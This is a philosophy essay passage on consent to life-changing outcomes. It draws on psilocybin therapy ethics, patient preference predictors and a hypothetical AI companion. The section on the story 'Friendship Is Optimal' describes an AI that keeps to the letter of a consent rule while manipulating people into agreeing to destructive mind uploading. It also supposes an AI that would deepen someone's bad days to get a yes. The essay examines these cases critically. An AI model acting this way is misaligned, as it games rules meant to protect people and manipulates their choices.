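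Taylor (2024) argues in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance* that autonomy is not all that matters, because a person can choose autonomously while knowing too little for her choice to count as consent. For example, a man who signs a contract in a language he can't read may be acting entirely on his own initiative, but it is doubtful that he has agreed to its specific terms.

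It would be sensible to require that Mara know how bad the results could be, whether she could undo them, that her values might change, and how much of this nobody can tell her. She could know all of this about a life she has never experienced. If the life were incomprehensible to her, she could still understand limits such as "you will always be able to see your brother", but some of the harms might be incomprehensible too. Conitzer's ants could have listed many dangers without including infection, and a promise to protect them from everything on the list wouldn't have covered it.

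### Psychedelic therapy

Doctors already ask some patients to agree to an experience that they can't picture and that may change their values. In trials of psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, patients with depression, addiction or anxiety about dying take it with therapists beside them. BMJ's *The trip is not the transformation* (2026) describes one patient who had been drinking since he was seventeen and for whom alcohol became "irrelevant" after a single session.

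Smith and Sisti (2021), in *Ethics and ego dissolution*, argue that psilocybin treatment needs an enhanced form of consent. Patients often report losing their sense of self, or meeting God or some deeper reality, and say they can't put it into words. An atheist might accept that other patients have these experiences but assume he wouldn't take one seriously himself. If the session left him believing in God, he might be glad, even though he would have considered that a loss beforehand. His wife might also consider it a loss.

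A patient on ordinary antidepressants can see how they affect her and stop, so a few minutes' discussion is usually enough for consent. Psilocybin can have its effects after one dose, leaving no time to reconsider. Smith and Sisti therefore want doctors to discuss possible changes in values and personality, rare risks such as psychosis, and whether the therapist may hold the patient's hand. Doctors would tell patients that they may become more spiritual and that their families may find them different, then ask, "Would any of these changes be difficult for you?" They would also say that the drug may work partly by making people suggestible, even if hearing this made it less effective. By the same standard, Mara's AI should explain how the companion would change her even if the explanation spoiled the effect.

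Jacobs thinks these measures serve only one of consent's two purposes, which are to stop doctors from treating people without permission and to help patients choose what fits their values. He accepts that a well-prepared patient can give permission. But he doesn't think she can weigh the treatment against her values if she can't know what it is like or which values she will have afterwards.

His best example is a trial with people who smoked an average of 18 cigarettes a day and had tried to quit an average of seven times. Many of those who quit later called quitting one of the least important effects of the treatment. They had agreed to a treatment for smoking, and it changed them in ways they considered much more important. Such changes aren't always welcome. In an early analysis that combined several psilocybin studies, 18% of participants said their values had changed for the better and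 5% said for the worse. For relationships, the figures were 25% and 7%.

Villiger, who has written several papers on consent under ignorance, replies that doctors can't have a duty to explain what nobody can explain. If they tell the patient what can't be known, she can decide whether to take the chance. If her ignorance made consent impossible, a rule meant to protect patients' choices would force doctors to refuse her a treatment she wanted.

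He also thinks some patients can weigh the treatment against their values without picturing it. A severely depressed patient knows that her life is terrible and that she wants her outlook to change. Early trials suggest that more than half of patients respond and that lasting harm is rare, though the trials were small and carefully supervised, and excluded people at high risk of psychosis. Villiger contrasts her with a saxophonist from L. A. Paul's book who was born blind and has built a good life around sound and touch. An operation that gave him sight might disturb everything he values, and he has no misery to escape. Villiger doubts that most smokers are in the depressed patient's position either.

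This seems right, and it weakens Mara's case for accepting. She is more like the saxophonist, because her life is going reasonably well and nobody has tried the companion. A desperately lonely person would have a better reason to accept, but would still lack the trial results that the depressed patient relies on.

Smith and Sisti point out that we accept people's consent to marriages, jobs and ordinary psychotherapy, although nobody can fully imagine these beforehand. Villiger answers that psychotherapy usually changes people slowly, so they can stop if they don't like the direction. Jacobs adds that a spouse isn't a professional with a duty of care towards a vulnerable person. How much the difference in speed matters depends on when patients who take psychedelics change. According to the BMJ piece, some researchers and ethicists "for a while" thought of psychedelics as working like Paul's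 vampire bite, in one irreversible moment. If most of the change comes in the following weeks, as its title suggests, patients have more chance to influence it than that picture implies.

### Predicting a yes

An AI with a good enough model of Mara might predict her answer instead of asking her. Bioethicists have proposed something similar for patients who can't speak for themselves. Doctors usually ask a relative what an unconscious patient would want. In *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (2006), Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler reviewed studies in which relatives and other surrogates predicted patients' choices, and found that the predictions were right 68% of the time.

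An early proposal was to predict a patient's choice from what people of similar age, sex and background tend to choose. Critics objected that this evidence was about people other than the patient. Even if 80% of women like Mara would refuse a ventilator, a doctor learns nothing about Mara's own reasons from that figure.

Earp and colleagues (2024) tried to answer this objection in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. They proposed a language model trained on the patient's own material, such as her emails and earlier treatment decisions. They argue that it could predict individuals' preferences more accurately and would reflect each patient's own reasons and values more directly.

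That is an improvement, but a model could still predict the right answer for reasons that were never hers. It would also be predicting the person she was when she wrote the emails. Villiger describes a similar worry about people who leave instructions for their care in case they get dementia. When they write the instructions, they don't know what the disease will be like or what they will want once they have it.

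The model's accuracy is also hard to establish. Researchers can ask healthy people what they would want and compare their answers with the model's, but this only tests predictions about illnesses they are imagining. More general tests aren't very encouraging so far, since the digital twins in the 2025 mega-study captured very little of what made each person different.

Even a perfectly accurate prediction that someone would agree isn't permission. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes two things doctors might mean when they presume consent: that the patient has probably agreed, which is false if nobody asked her, or that she would agree if she could. The second is a good reason to treat someone who is unconscious, but Mara is awake and can be asked. If her neighbour correctly predicts that she would lend him her car, he still has to ask before taking it. Asking lets her find out where he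 is going, insist that he fill the tank, or say no because she is in a bad mood.

Predicting people's answers instead of asking them would also remove the chance to catch mistakes. If an AI acted on predictions for a million people and was 99% accurate, it would be wrong about roughly 10,000 of them, and none of them could have corrected it beforehand.

### An AI that has to ask

A rule that requires a real answer may not offer much protection either. *Friendship Is Optimal* (2012), a story by the pseudonymous writer Iceman, is about an AI that runs an online game based on the cartoon *My Little Pony*. Its goal is to satisfy people's values through friendship and ponies. It wants people to move into the game permanently by letting it copy their minds, which destroys their brains. It can do this only to people who have agreed out loud, so it studies each person and becomes extremely good at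 getting them to agree. As people leave, the world outside empties and staying gets harder, and in the end almost everyone agrees.

The AI never breaks its rule, and the people who move mostly love their new lives. It would be hard to show that the AI coerced them. Philosophers usually define coercion as a threat to make someone seriously worse off unless they agree, and the AI doesn't need threats. Some philosophers also think consent isn't voluntary enough if the offer unfairly takes away a person's other options. No single offer in the story does this, but after a billion people have accepted, the last few million have lost most of what made staying attractive.

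The rule also counts answers in a lopsided way. Someone can refuse a thousand times and the AI can ask again, but one yes is final. Suppose that on any given day there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that Mara is tired or sad enough to agree. If the AI asks her every day for ten years, the chance that she agrees at least once is

1 − 0.999³⁶⁵⁰ ≈ 0.97.

If a yes counted only when she repeated it a month later, the chance would fall to about 0.4%, assuming her bad days were independent of each other. An AI with the same aim would then have a reason to make her bad days last longer. The rule would work better if it also limited how often the AI could ask and barred it from making her other options worse. But each addition blocks only a method somebody has thought of, and an AI this capable would probably think of others.

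### Agreeing in smaller steps

Mara could consent in stages, first to an evening with the companion, then a week, then a month. This is the natural remedy when someone hasn't experienced an outcome, because she would understand more at each stage. But she might compare each stage only with the one before. Suppose she sees friends on eight evenings a month, and this number falls by 5% each month, which she hardly notices. After two years it has fallen to 8 × 0.95²⁴, or about 2.3 evenings. She might never have agreed to that in one step. At each stage, the AI should also show her how her life compares with the one she had at the beginning.

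A trial she can leave protects her only if she would actually leave when she should. In the earlier example, a good life was worth +100 with a probability of 0.6 and a bad one −80 with a probability of 0.4. Say she can leave a bad life after a month, having lost only 20, and would do so with probability *p*. Accepting is then worth

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × [20*p* + 80(1 − *p*)] = 28 + 24*p*.

The right to leave is worth 24 to her if she would always use it, and nothing if she never would. The chance that she would use it, *p*, may be lowest with a companion that is bad for her but very good at keeping her attached. She would also need something to go back to, which the last people outside the game no longer had.

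Medicine protects people's right to leave by not letting them waive it. Someone in a clinical trial can withdraw at any time, whatever she signed. Many legal systems also will not force a surrogate mother to hand over a baby she has come to love, even though she agreed to before the pregnancy. Mara's right to leave should likewise hold even if she offers to waive it. The arrangement could also end every year unless she renewed it after a month away from the companion, which would make leaving the default.

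None of this helps if the changed Mara doesn't want to leave. She will renew every year, though her earlier self might have been horrified. Smith and Sisti discuss a smaller version of this problem. If a patient agreed beforehand to the therapist holding her hand but objects during the session, the therapist must not touch her, even though the drug may have impaired her judgement. If she refused beforehand but asks for it during the session, touching her may be right, but ideally a second therapist should first help assess her change of mind. A similar rule for Mara would let her leave whenever she asked, but have someone else check her reasons for staying. If she passed the check, it is hard to see what would justify forcing her to leave. Her earlier self's objections would be a reason to talk to her, and perhaps to insist on the month away, but she is the one who would have to live with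 the result.

An independent adviser could do the checking. A friend or doctor might notice that Mara seemed frightened, or that she couldn't say what she had agreed to. But they would understand the design no better than she did, so they couldn't tell whether the eighth year would be good. Another AI might be able to tell, but she would need a reason to trust it. William Smith and the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum have suggested that psychedelic patients talk to earlier patients. Jacobs thinks this is useful but limited, like asking a Carthusian monk what decades of near-total silence are like. Mara should at least hear from people who left their companions as well as those who stayed. An adviser with his own companion may also have been changed by it.

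Mara could instead consent to a process, agreeing to rules about how the AI may change her life without approving any particular life. Similarly, American regulations have since 2018 let people who donate blood to research permit future studies without approving each one. This is probably the only kind of consent she could give to an incomprehensible outcome, but its value depends on what the rules exclude. Jacobs imagines paying $20 to roll a die and get an unknown surprise. A person can agree to that freely, partly because it costs her only $20. Mara would be risking her future, so she should set limits in terms she understands, such as no deception, no change that she can't reverse, and no end to her Sundays with her brother. The process could still lead to a terrible outcome that her limits didn't cover.

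Most of these remedies fail when the outcome is irreversible. Someone could visit the pony world for a year before moving in, but the visit wouldn't show her what it is like to be unable to leave, and asking for her consent again after the last step would be pointless. Medicine does allow irreversible treatments such as sterilisation, but other people have lived with the results and can describe them. When a change is irreversible and nobody has lived with it, Mara's agreement might still count as permission, as it does when someone volunteers for a dangerous expedition, but it would be a poor reason for the AI to make the offer.

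### People who didn't agree

All these remedies assume the decision is mainly Mara's. But her brother would lose some of her company, and if most people in her town accepted companions, those who didn't would find it harder to meet anyone.

Giving everyone a veto wouldn't work. Suppose a town of 10,000 people is considering a change that would affect them all, and each person is independently 99.9% likely to agree. The chance that all of them agree is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. Almost no change would happen, even when nearly everyone wanted it, and the town would impose its present way of life on anybody who hated it.

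Governments don't ask for individual consent to such changes. They alter traffic rules that affect how many people die on the roads, and ban smoking in bars partly to push smokers to quit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most people accept this from a government but would condemn a doctor who humiliated a patient into giving up cigarettes. The usual substitute for consent is a vote. This seems reasonable for traffic rules because voters know what roads are like and can elect someone else if the new rules turn out badly. People voting on a way of living that none of them could imagine would be relying on the AI's forecast, just as Mara is. If the change altered what they valued, their votes in the next election might only reflect how much their values had changed.

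A town could let one district try the new life first, with free movement in both directions. This would protect people who didn't want that life, as long as the other districts still had enough people to keep the schools and cafés open. Children born in the new district wouldn't have agreed to anything, but the same is true of children everywhere. The parents of the first of these children could at least describe another way of living, but after two or three generations there might be nobody left who remembered one.
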